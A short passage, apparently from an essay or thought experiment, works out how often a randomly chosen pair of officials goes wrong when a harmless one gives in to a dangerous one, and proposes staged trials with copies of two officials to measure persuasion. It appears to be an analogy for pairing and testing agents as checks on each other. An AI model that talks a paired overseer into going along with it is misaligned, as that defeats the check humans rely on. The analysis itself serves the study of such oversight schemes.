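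These figures assume that a harmless person would never go along with a dangerous one. In practice, someone might be deceived, frightened or worn down. Suppose a harmless partner gives in one time in ten. The chance that a pair chosen by lot goes wrong is then:

0.05² + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 1.2%

That is no better than one person who passed the test. Two people who both passed it would go wrong about 0.24% of the time. Requiring unanimity also lets any one person block a decision the city urgently needs, or demand something in return for a vote.

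The city could also run staged tests, putting copies of Irene and Victor in office together 3,000 times and counting how often he talks her into something. Even if power has never tempted her, she may be a poor check on a colleague who is charming, patient and always nearby.
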